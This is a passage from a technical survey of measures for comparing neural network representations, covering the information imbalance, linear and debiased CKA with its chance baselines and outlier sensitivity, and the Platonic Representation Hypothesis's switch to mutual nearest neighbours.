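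The choice of $k$ mattered less. The curves kept their shape over a wide range of values, and the transition became hard to see only at $k = 300$, the number of images in each class. Changing the total number of images while keeping the ratio of classes to images per class constant also made little difference to the pattern.

They also found that around layer 34, some images became hubs, which are images that appear among the neighbours of a very large number of others. Most of these hubs showed dots or blobs on a uniform background. The most frequent one was on 75,663 of the 90,000 neighbour lists, or 84%. If the same image were a hub at that frequency in two representations, it would be on both lists for at least 68% of the images. This alone would add about 0.023 to the overlap, compared with a chance baseline of 0.0003. Two representations can therefore score well above chance partly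 because the same generic images are hubs in both, even if their neighbour lists have little else in common.

### From shared neighbours to ranks

Glielmo and Laio, who also worked on the overlap study, helped to develop the information imbalance, a score that keeps the information beyond the $k$-th neighbour. Glielmo and colleagues wanted to help researchers decide which features they can drop from a dataset. In medicine or materials science, a dataset may contain a few hundred cases and thousands of measured features. Each choice of features gives a different distance between cases. The information imbalance measures how well one distance predicts another, and the two distances can also come from two layers of a network.

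To compute the information imbalance from A to B, one finds each input's nearest neighbour in A and looks up that neighbour's rank in B. Doing this for all $n$ inputs gives $n$ ranks. Glielmo and colleagues write the distribution of these ranks in B, given rank 1 in A, as $p(r^B \mid r^A = 1)$. The ranks are all 1 if A predicts B perfectly, and every rank from 1 to $n - 1$ is equally likely if the two are unrelated.

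The exact definition replaces ranks with a continuous quantity, the copula variable. For a given point and a given distance, the copula variable $c_A$ is the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within that distance. A value of 0.02 means that 2% of the data lie closer. In a finite dataset, $r^A / n$ estimates it. This conversion removes the units and the scale of the distances, but a result in statistics known as Sklar's theorem guarantees that it preserves the whole dependence between the two distances. Glielmo and colleagues then define

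$$\Delta(A \to B) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} 2\,\mathbb{E}[\,c_B \mid c_A = \epsilon\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. In words, one takes pairs of points that are extremely close in A, averages the share of the data that lies between them in B, and doubles it. For unrelated representations that share averages one half, so doubling it gives 1. With $n$ inputs, the closest pairs available are the nearest neighbours, and the estimate is

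$$\Delta(A \to B) \approx \frac{2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[\,r^B \mid r^A = 1\,]$$

or twice the mean rank divided by the number of inputs. Unlike CKA and mutual kNN, a low value means close agreement. The estimate can also exceed 1 if the nearest neighbours in A happen to be unusually far apart in B.

*Compressing local atomic neighbourhood descriptors* (Darby, Kermode and Csányi, 2021) contrasts the information imbalance, which concerns only the nearest neighbours, with the correlation between all the distances in one space and all those in the other.

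### Four relations between two spaces

The imbalance from A to B usually differs from the imbalance from B to A, and Glielmo and colleagues use the two values together to distinguish four relations between A and B. They illustrate most of these relations with points from a three-dimensional Gaussian that is ten times as wide along $x$ and $y$ as along $z$.

| Relation | Δ(A→B) | Δ(B→A) | Example |
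|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | near 0 | near 0 | A uses $x, y, z$; B uses $x, y$ |
| Independent | near 1 | near 1 | A uses $x$; B uses $y$ |
| A contains B | near 0 | clearly higher | A uses $x, y$; B uses $x$ |
| Partly shared | in between | about the same | A and B each use three of four coordinates, two of them in common |

The last example needs a fourth dimension, so they took it from a separate Gaussian that is equally wide in all directions.

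The case of containment shows why the measure is asymmetric. Two points that are close in both $x$ and $y$ are close in $x$, so $\Delta(xy \to x)$ approaches 0 as the number of points grows. But two points with nearly the same $x$ can have very different values of $y$, so for this Gaussian $\Delta(x \to xy)$ approaches about 0.56. It stays below 1 because two points that agree in $x$ still tend to be closer in $xy$ than two points chosen at random.

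The two spaces in the first example are only approximately "equivalent". Points that agree exactly in $x$ and $y$ can still differ in $z$, so $\Delta(xy \to xyz)$ would level off at about 0.005 however many points one collected. The missing coordinate has little effect because its spread is small compared with that of the other two.

A space can also contain the information in another without having more dimensions. Acevedo and colleagues give the example of $y = x^2$, where $x$ determines $y$ but $y$ does not determine the sign of $x$. Suppose $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Points that are close in $x$ are also close in $y$, so $\Delta(x \to y)$ approaches 0. In the other direction, the nearest neighbour in $y$ of a point at $x = 0.8$ is equally likely to be near $x = 0.8$ or near $x = -0.8$. If it is near −0.8, about 90% of all points are closer in $x$ to the point at 0.8 than this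 neighbour is. Averaging over all positions and both cases gives $\Delta(y \to x)$ of about 0.67. Linear CKA between $x$ and $y$ is 0, because the contributions of the two halves of the curve to the covariance cancel out.

Acevedo and colleagues also tested the asymmetry on artificial data. They drew 2,500 vectors from a ten-dimensional Gaussian, passed them through a linear map and added noise. The maps kept anywhere from one to all ten dimensions. The imbalance from the original to the noisy copy was clearly lower than the reverse. CKA, representational similarity analysis and the overlap all tracked how much of the original information remained, but each gives a single number for a pair of representations and so cannot show which holds more information.

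A second test compared a vector of 100 independent components with a shortened version that kept only some of them. The imbalance responded more to changes when few components were kept, because the overlap is near its chance baseline when the match is poor, while the mean rank can still fall. The overlap responded more when most components were kept, because the neighbours already rank near the top and the mean rank can fall little further.

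### The number of inputs and neighbours

The definition takes the limit as the distance between pairs goes to zero, but nearest neighbours in a real dataset are a finite distance apart. With $n$ inputs, the nearest neighbour corresponds to a copula variable of about $1/n$, so adding inputs brings the estimate closer to the limit. In the Gaussian example, the estimate of $\Delta(xy \to x)$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

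Adding inputs brings nearest neighbours closer much more slowly in high-dimensional data. If the data fill $d$ dimensions, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$. In ten dimensions, going from a thousand inputs to a million only halves it. An imbalance computed on a thousand inputs therefore measures agreement at moderate distances.

The estimate also never reaches 0, because ranks start at 1. Even two identical representations have a mean rank of 1 and an imbalance of $2/n$, which is a negligible 0.002 for a thousand inputs but 0.4 for five. Some researchers use different conventions. *Maximally informative feature selection using Information Imbalance*, which applies the method to the severity of COVID-19, gives the nearest neighbour a rank of 0. Umar, Tezoh and colleagues (2025) do the same in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural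 Representations*, and divide by $n - 2$ instead of $n$ when they write out the sum. With both changes, the minimum is 0 and the value for unrelated representations is 1. Acevedo and colleagues count from 1 but divide by $n - 1$. For a thousand inputs, these choices change the result by a few thousandths at most.

Using only one neighbour per input makes the estimate noisy when inputs are few. A simple extension averages the ranks in B of the $k$ nearest neighbours in A:

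$$\Delta_k(A \to B) = \frac{2}{n^2 k} \sum_{i} \sum_{j:\, r^A_{ij} \le k} r^B_{ij}$$

Using the $k$ nearest neighbours in A gives $k$ times as many ranks, but it includes pairs that are further apart in A, so it moves away from the small-distance limit. It also raises the floor to $(k+1)/n$. *Automatic feature selection and weighting in molecular systems using Differentiable Information Imbalance* (2024) gives a smoother version in which every input contributes, with a weight that falls off exponentially after the nearest neighbour. The result changes smoothly with the distances in A, so a computer can search for the feature weights that best predict B.

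### The link to entropy

The imbalance is a mean rank, but it also limits how much information one representation can lack about another. *Robust inference of causality in high-dimensional dynamical processes from the Information Imbalance* (Del Tatto, Fortunato and colleagues, 2023) showed this link using entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The paper used the imbalance to detect which of several variables influence which over time.

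The argument is short. Take the copula variable $c_B$ for pairs that are very close in A, and let $m$ be its mean and $H$ its entropy. Of all distributions over positive numbers with mean $m$, the exponential distribution has the highest entropy, $1 + \ln m$. So $H \le 1 + \ln m$, and rearranging this gives

$$\Delta(A \to B) = 2m \ge 2e^{H - 1}$$

If A is uninformative, $c_B$ is uniform between 0 and 1, its entropy is 0, and the bound is $2/e$, or about 0.74. The more informative A is about B, the more negative the entropy becomes. A low imbalance therefore implies a low conditional entropy, so A contains a lot of information about distances in B. Acevedo and colleagues describe the imbalance as a proxy for conditional cross-entropy, which they would have preferred to measure but which is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of dimensions.

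Umar and colleagues calculated the bound for two Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$, where it equals $\frac{2}{e}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e^{\rho^2/2}$. In this case the imbalance for very many inputs also has an exact formula,

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi} \arcsin\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{3 - 2\rho^2}}$$

and it is the same in both directions. The table sets both against linear CKA, which here is $\rho^2$.

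| Correlation | Linear CKA | Information imbalance | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The gap between the last two columns closes as the correlation rises, as Umar and colleagues also found in simulations. The imbalance is also much stricter than CKA. At a correlation of 0.9, CKA is 0.81, but two inputs that are neighbours in one variable still have about a quarter of all inputs between them in the other.

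A high imbalance, however, does not prove that A lacks information about B. In the example of $y = x^2$, $\Delta(y \to x)$ is 0.67, yet $y$ determines $x$ completely except for its sign. Half of the nearest neighbours in $y$ rank near the top in $x$ and half rank far down, so the mean is the same as if all of them had middling ranks. Glielmo and colleagues considered using the entropy of the rank distribution instead of its mean and report that this made no substantial difference in their tests, but it would make a difference in this example.

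### Early uses and the DADApy software

Glielmo and colleagues first applied the imbalance outside machine learning. In one study, they compared ten indicators of government COVID-19 policy with the number of deaths and the share of positive tests two weeks later. The imbalance from policies to outcomes was close to 1 with only one or two policies and fell to about 0.28 with nearly all ten, while the reverse imbalance remained high. They interpreted this as evidence that the policies worked, but the asymmetry alone is weak evidence of causation because ten variables can more easily predict two than the reverse.

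They also used the measure to shorten a standard numerical description of how atoms are arranged in carbon. They selected 16 of its 324 components, which were enough for an accurate model of the material's energy. They suggested using the measure to compare the hidden layers of neural networks, which researchers have since done with language models.

Darby and colleagues showed with similar descriptions that a low imbalance on one evaluation set does not guarantee a low one on another. One of their compressed versions left out the chemical elements and kept only the atoms' positions. It was almost equivalent to the full description for a collection of amino acids, but lost a great deal of information for molten metal alloys. They think this is because each amino acid molecule had settled into its most stable shape, from which one can infer the elements. In the alloys, one could not infer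 the elements from the positions.

Glielmo, Macocco and colleagues (2022) made the neighbourhood overlap and the information imbalance easier to use by including both in *DADApy*, a free Python package for analysing high-dimensional data. The package needs only the distances between inputs, so it also works for data without coordinates, such as protein sequences. By storing just the 100 nearest neighbours of each input, it can run many of its analyses on a million points within minutes on an ordinary laptop. These lists are enough to compute the overlap when $k$ is at most 100. They may not be enough for the imbalance, because an input's nearest neighbour in A may rank thousandth in B, and finding that rank requires counting the inputs that are closer in B.

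### The five points again

In the five-point example, A places the inputs a to e at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12, and B places them at 0, 3, 1, 8 and 20. Each row below gives an input's nearest neighbour in one representation and that neighbour's rank in the other.

| Input | Nearest in A | Its rank in B | Nearest in B | Its rank in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 2 | c | 2 |
| b | a | 2 | c | 2 |
| c | b | 2 | a | 2 |
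| d | c | 2 | b | 3 |
| e | d | 1 | d | 1 |

Only e has the same nearest neighbour in both representations, so mutual kNN at $k = 1$ is 1/5, just below the chance baseline of 1/4. At $k = 2$, a, b and c each keep both neighbours, while d and e keep one of two. The score is then 4/5, well above the baseline of 1/2. The comparison with chance depends on $k$ here because most nearest neighbours in one representation are second-nearest in the other, and $k = 1$ leaves those out.

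The information imbalance captures this near miss without a cut-off. The ranks in B add up to 9, with a mean of 1.8, so $\Delta(A \to B)$ is 2/5 × 1.8, or 0.72. The ranks in A add up to 10, so $\Delta(B \to A)$ is 0.80. Both lie between the minimum of 0.4 and the value of 1 for unrelated representations. Here A predicts B slightly better than B predicts A, but the whole difference comes from the rank of d's neighbour. Using two neighbours per input reverses the order, since $\Delta_2(A \to B)$ is 0.76 and $\Delta_2(B \to A)$ is 0.68. Five inputs are far too few to establish which representation predicts the other better.

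Linear CKA for the same data is 0.92, mainly because of the distant input e. In the neighbour scores, e counts no more than any other input, so the disagreement over b and c matters much more. Swapping b and c in B barely raises CKA, but it raises mutual kNN at $k = 1$ from 0.2 to 1 and lowers the imbalance to its minimum in both directions.

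## 2020 to 2025: outliers, dimension and sample size in CKA

After 2019, researchers used linear CKA to compare wide networks with deep ones and vision transformers with convolutional networks. Some of their results turned out to depend on a small share of the evaluation set.

### The block structure

In 2021 Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith computed linear CKA between every two layers of a network and plotted the results as a heatmap. In very deep or very wide networks, many consecutive layers had almost the same representation and formed a bright square on the heatmap. They called this the block structure. It suggested that the layers inside the block were redundant. When they trained the same design from a different random start, a block appeared again, but the representations inside it were very different from those in the first network's block.

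A year later, the same researchers explained both observations in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022). They started from the fact that one principal component accounts for most of the variance in every layer of a block, so CKA between two of these layers is approximately the squared cosine between their first components. Most images had small values along that component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another. In some networks trained on tissue slides, they had plain pink backgrounds.

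To test whether these images caused the block, the researchers removed them from the evaluation set. Removing the most dominant 10% eliminated the block in all three training runs of a 164-layer network. In one run, removing 1% was enough, or about 100 of the 10,000 test images. The researchers also made artificial images by filling the whole frame with the colour of the top left pixel, and these activated the layers even more strongly than the originals.

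The dominant images are a real feature of these networks, because their activations are much larger. But a high CKA inside the block mostly shows that the layers react strongly to the same few images, and gives little evidence about the other images. Likewise, the low CKA between two training runs may only mean that one network reacts to blue and the other to white. Blocks also appeared with other kernels, though less strongly than with the linear one. When the researchers penalised any first component that held more than 20% of a layer's variance, the block disappeared and accuracy did not fall.

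### Moving a single input

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far a few inputs can move the score. They took a centred representation $X$ and made a copy in which some of the inputs shift by a distance $c$ in one direction, while a group $S$ stays where it is. If $S$ makes up a share $\rho$ of the inputs, then as $c$ grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

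$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the average vector of the group $S$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. PR is the participation ratio, which measures the effective number of dimensions. It equals $d$ when the variance is the same in all $d$ directions and 1 when all the variance lies along one direction. For two directions with variances 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2.

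Only the gap between the two groups matters, so the same formula covers moving one input while the others stay fixed. The first factor is then $1/(n-1)$. If we take two copies of representation A from the five-point example and move only c further and further away in one of them, CKA between the copies falls from 1 towards 0.03. With 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 25, the limit for moving one input of average length is 0.0005. Mutual kNN would fall by at most about $2/n$, or 0.0002, if that input was on an average number of neighbour lists.

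Such a shift need not affect what the network does. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift, that layer's output does not change. Davari and colleagues also considered two classes that a linear classifier can separate. As one class moves away from the other, parallel to the boundary, CKA approaches the limit above, but the same classifier still separates the classes with the same margin.

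They also used optimisation to alter networks so that CKA was high or low, without substantially changing the networks' behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues add that this worked for several layers at once, with the CKA values chosen in advance. The dominant images show that ordinary training also places some inputs far from the rest, although these manipulations were deliberate and an unlimited shift is an extreme case. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that two networks work differently, at least until one has checked for outliers.

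### Does CKA track what a network can do?

A score can also fail in the opposite way, by staying high when a network has lost an ability. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested for both errors in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They wanted a measure to respond to changes that affect function (sensitivity) but not to other changes (specificity). They compared linear CKA with PWCCA and with the orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure. To compute the Procrustes distance, they centred both tables and scaled them to the same overall size, rotated one to fit the other as closely as possible, and added up the squared differences that remained.

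Their first test of specificity used pairs of BERT models, language models with 12 layers of 768 units, trained from different random starts. PWCCA gave a larger distance between the two models' seventh layers than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer together than layers 4 and 7 or layers 7 and 10 of one model.

To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. After each deletion they trained a simple classifier to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The classifier was 80% accurate with all components, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance from the full representation exceeded the typical distance between the representations of two models trained from different random starts.

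| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the removal of components until only about 23 of the 768 were left. By then, the classifier had lost most of its advantage over guessing.

They then ran a larger comparison. In each collection of representations, they took the most accurate one as a reference. For every other representation, they measured its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation between distance and accuracy difference, which is higher when the measure tracks function better.

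| What varies | Ability measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start (BERT) | matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Layer and random start (BERT) | positive or negative sentences | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start and deleted components (BERT) | positive or negative sentences | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of fine-tuning (BERT) | unfamiliar inference problems | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
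| Random start of all training (BERT) | inference with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random start of all training (BERT) | inference with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Layer and random start (image networks) | CIFAR-100 classes | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Random start (image networks) | corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

CKA did best when the representations came from different layers, the kind of test Kornblith and colleagues had used to recommend it. It did worst of the three when the differences lay in smaller components or between fine-tuning runs. None of the measures did well on antonyms, numbers or corrupted images.

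The fine-tuning result also casts doubt on the idea that a good score should treat networks from different random starts as the same. The 100 models in that test had similar accuracy on familiar sentences, but their accuracy on the unfamiliar problems ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Some of the differences between random starts were therefore differences in function, and PWCCA and the Procrustes distance detected more of them than CKA did.

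CKA has low sensitivity because it weights components by their variance. Ding and colleagues compare the measures on two representations that have the same components and differ only in the spread along each one, $s_i$ in the first and $t_i$ in the second. The squared Procrustes distance is $\sum_i (s_i - t_i)^2$, while CKA depends on the products $s_i^2 t_i^2$. A component with a tenth of the largest component's spread counts for about a hundredth as much in the Procrustes distance, but a ten-thousandth as much in CKA.

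Later tests did not settle which measure is best. Klabunde and colleagues describe a study of image networks with deleted neurons, where CKA and the Procrustes distance both tracked function better than the CCA scores did. They found that no measure was consistently best across such studies. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with stitching, in which the first part of one network feeds into the last part of another to see if the combination still works. It concludes that CKA is harder to interpret because its values have no intuitive meaning. It also finds that CKA and stitching can give very different results on artificial inputs that the first network represents in the same way as ordinary test images.

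### Why unrelated representations do not score zero

A CKA of 0.5 is hard to interpret partly because the score for unrelated representations is not zero, and depends on the layers and the number of inputs. Linear CKA adds up the squared covariances between the units of two layers. If the layers are unrelated, each covariance would be zero over infinitely many inputs, but over a finite number it is slightly positive or negative. Squaring makes these errors positive, so they add up instead of cancelling, and two layers of 1,024 units have over a million of them. Gröger and colleagues calculate that for $d_x$ and $d_y$ uncorrelated units of variance 1, the expected sum with $n$ inputs is $d_x d_y/(n-1)$.

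The kernel matrices lead to the same conclusion. Every input has a positive similarity with itself in both representations, so the diagonal entries of both matrices are positive however the inputs are paired. When there are many dimensions and few inputs, these entries make up a large part of both matrices.

Shi and colleagues give the exact chance baseline of CKA when one randomly re-pairs the inputs. The derivation takes only a few steps. Averaging the centred matrix $\tilde L$ over all possible re-pairings gives

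$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde L_{\text{shuffled}}] = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\tilde L}{n-1}\,H$$

where $H$ is the centring matrix. All the detail in $\tilde L$ averages out, leaving one positive value along the diagonal and one small negative value everywhere else. Multiplying this matrix by $\tilde K$ entry by entry and adding up gives $\mathrm{tr}\,\tilde K\,\mathrm{tr}\,\tilde L/(n-1)$. Shuffling does not alter the norms in the denominator of CKA, so

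$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\tilde K)^2}{\lVert \tilde K \rVert_F^2}$$

This is the same participation ratio as before, because the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues and the squared norm is the sum of their squares. The formula makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed. In the five-point example, both representations are one-dimensional, so both ratios are 1 and the baseline is 1/4, while the actual score is 0.92.

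A representation with one extremely distant input has a participation ratio close to 1, so the formula gives it a chance baseline with $X$ of $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}/(n-1)$, where PR is the participation ratio of $X$. This is the limit that Davari and colleagues found when the input being moved has average length. Moving one typical input far enough therefore lowers CKA to chance, even though all the other inputs stay in place.

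Independent Gaussian features with the same variance in all $d$ dimensions give the highest baselines. With infinitely many inputs their participation ratio would be $d$. In a finite sample some directions vary more than others by chance, which lowers the ratio to about $nd/(n+d)$. The baseline for two such representations is therefore about $d/(n+d)$:

| Dimensions | Baseline with 1,024 inputs | Baseline with 10,000 inputs |
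|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Murphy and colleagues showed this effect with random matrices. They compared a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with others that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. CKA rose steadily with the number of columns. A formula they quote for matrices of unequal width gives a rise from about 0.07 to 0.71.

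Shuffled real features usually score much lower than Gaussian noise of the same width, because most of their variance lies along a few directions. With 1,024 inputs, two layers of 4,096 units that each have an effective dimension (participation ratio) of 20 have a baseline of about 0.02, compared with 0.80 for the noise. Width only sets an upper limit on the baseline, and the participation ratio determines its actual value. This ratio can differ between layers of the same network, so a higher CKA in one layer may reflect a more even spread of variance instead of closer agreement. One remedy is to rescale each score against scores from randomly re-paired inputs, as Gröger and colleagues later did, and another is to remove the bias from the formula.

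### Debiased CKA

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, trace the bias to the terms that use the same input twice. HSIC is meant to be an average over pairs of independently chosen inputs, but the usual formula also includes each input paired with itself. Setting the diagonals to zero removes these terms directly. The row and column means must then change too, because they no longer include the diagonal. The unbiased estimator first sets the diagonal of $K$ to zero and then computes, for $i \neq j$,

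$$K^U_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} K_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} K_{lj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{l,m} K_{lm}$$

with zeros again on the diagonal. The same steps turn $L$ into $L^U$. The unbiased HSIC and debiased CKA are then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\sum_{i \neq j} K^U_{ij} L^U_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{deb}} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} K^U_{ij} L^U_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} (K^U_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} (L^U_{ij})^2}}$$

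Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1. Shi and colleagues prove that random re-pairing gives it an average of exactly zero, whatever the participation ratios, and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$. For 1,024 inputs the standard deviation is 0.0014, so even a debiased score of 0.01 would be far outside the range expected by chance. Kornblith and colleagues added the correction to an updated version of their 2019 paper, but some later studies still used the uncorrected score.

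Debiasing does not solve the problem of outliers. In the five-point example, debiased CKA is 0.88 instead of 0.92, and pairs that include the distant input e still account for two thirds of the sum in the numerator. Nguyen and colleagues had used the unbiased estimator when they studied the block structure. They averaged it over batches of 256 images, which works because the average converges to the same value for any batch size.

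The largest components also continue to dominate CKA. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares models with human brain scans using unbiased CKA and representational similarity analysis. CKA gave higher scores to a region late in the visual system, where a few dimensions dominate, and lower scores to early visual areas, whose responses are spread over many dimensions. The two methods still broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.91 across brain regions.

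### Shuffled brain recordings

Brain recordings typically have few inputs and many dimensions, so the bias matters more there than in most comparisons of networks. Murphy and colleagues used recordings of people looking at photographs of objects, with functional MRI for 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, for 1,854 images. Each method had three participants. They compared two image networks with the responses correctly paired to the images, with the responses shuffled so that they no longer matched the images, and with random numbers in place of the responses.

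With the scans, standard CKA was only slightly higher for the correct pairing than for the shuffled one, and with MEG it was the same for both. Random numbers also scored high. Without the shuffled control, a researcher could have concluded that both networks represent images much as the brain does. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data, slightly positive for correctly paired scans, and zero for correctly paired MEG data. It also recovered an established pattern that standard CKA had hidden, in which early visual areas match the lower layers of a network and later areas match the upper layers.

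Murphy and colleagues suggest that standard CKA partly reflects generic structure in brain data that survives shuffling. The baseline formula may give a more specific explanation. Shuffling the rows does not change the participation ratio, so the chance baseline stays the same. Replacing the responses with independent random numbers removes the correlations between neighbouring parts of the brain, which raises the participation ratio and therefore the score. This would also explain why random numbers with the same mean and spread as each real measurement scored no differently from other random numbers.

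### Noise that raises the score

The same problem occurs with language models. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) had a language model imagine the scene that each of 1,024 Wikipedia captions describes. They averaged its activations over the words it generated and compared the result with a vision model's representations of the images. To test whether averaging helps only because it reduces noise, they added random noise, equal in all directions, to the averaged vectors. They did this with the correct captions and again with the captions shuffled among the images.

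Adding noise or shuffling the captions raised standard CKA, although neither can improve the match between captions and images, so standard CKA can rank a degraded representation above the original. The rise from noise follows from the baseline formula, because noise in every direction spreads the variance more evenly and raises the participation ratio. Debiased CKA did not rise. With the correct captions, it was higher for the averaged vectors without noise than with it, and shuffling the captions removed this difference.

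Wang and colleagues used debiased CKA as their main score for this reason. They used mutual kNN only as a check because it depends on the choice of $k$ and is noisy on small evaluation sets.

### When the units are also a sample

Debiased CKA corrects for a limited number of inputs, but not for a limited number of units. Neuroscientists record from only a small fraction of the neurons in a region, and Chun and colleagues show that this makes debiased CKA too low. The reason is similar to the one for inputs. The denominator compares each representation with itself, so it includes terms that pair a neuron with itself, which inflate it. The numerator compares two separate sets of neurons, so it has no such terms.

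If $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of recorded neurons, and $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ are the participation ratios of the full populations, then debiased CKA is on average about

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{true}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}$$

If two perfectly matched populations each have an effective dimension of 300 and a researcher records 200 neurons from each, debiased CKA is about 0.40 instead of 1. Showing more images does not correct this. Chun and colleagues derived an estimator that also leaves out the terms with repeated neurons. In simulations with a true value of 1, it stayed close to 1 even with few neurons. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not unbiased.

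This correction is less clearly appropriate for artificial networks, because a researcher can record every unit in a layer. Comparing two particular layers requires no correction, since no units are missing. But if each layer is treated as a sample from a much wider network of the same kind, the formula predicts that debiased CKA will rise with width even if the underlying representation stays the same. With an effective dimension of 100, two perfectly matching representations would score about 0.39 with 64 units each and 0.98 with 4,096. Debiasing for inputs removes the rise with width caused by the chance baseline, but not the rise caused by sampling units.

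## 2024: mutual nearest neighbours, CKNNA and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Earlier studies mostly compared networks that process the same kind of data. Huh and colleagues used similarity scores to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a much broader claim that networks with different training data, tasks and types of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and networks gradually recover the world behind them.

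"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three pressures towards convergence. The more tasks a representation must serve, the fewer representations can serve them all. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger networks. These are conjectures about causes, and the experiments with similarity scores measure only whether representations agree.

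### The shared representation in theory

Huh and colleagues give one mathematical version of the shared representation. They imagine a world that consists of separate events, each of which one can observe as an image or as a text. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random, a method known as contrastive learning. The best it can do is to give observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ vectors with the inner product

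$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability of the two occurring close together and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information. Two observations that occur together five times as often as chance would predict have a value of log 5, or about 1.6.

Suppose every event has exactly one image and one text, and no two events share either. Two images then occur together exactly as often as their matching texts do. An image network and a text network will therefore learn the same kernel matrix, up to the constant.

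Centring removes the constant, so in this idealised world CKA between the two networks would be 1. The theory predicts agreement about all pairs of inputs, including distant ones. On their project page, Huh and colleagues also count two representations as the same if their kernels are. Their main experiments test the weaker claim that the two networks give each input the same nearest neighbours.

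*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tests its theory on colours, using two sources. The first is how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs. The second is the vectors for 20 colour words from two language models. When the colours are arranged in three dimensions according to each source, both arrangements look roughly like a standard map of human colour perception.

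Real images and texts do not correspond one to one, so Huh and colleagues suggest that the amount of information shared by images and texts may limit how closely their representations can agree. They also expect that systems built for one narrow task may never converge.

### Why they gave up CKA

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first used CKA and found only a very weak trend towards agreement, even among models that take the same kind of input. The paper describes CKA as too strict because it takes every pair of inputs into account. In its example, two models may disagree about exactly how dissimilar an orange and Bill Gates are, but for many purposes this doesn't matter.

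"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" therefore switched to mutual kNN, which counts only shared near neighbours. The reasoning is sensible, but the switch came after CKA showed little trend. The mutual kNN results are thus evidence of agreement about neighbours, and the CKA trial is some evidence against a similar trend in the full kernels.

### Do more capable vision models agree more?

To find out whether capable models are more alike, they compared 78 vision models:

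| Design | Number | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, from tiny to giant | 17 | Classification, self-supervised learning, or matching images with captions |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | Contrastive learning on photographs or synthetic images |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | None (random weights) |
| ResNet-18 | 49 | Contrastive learning on photographs or synthetic images |

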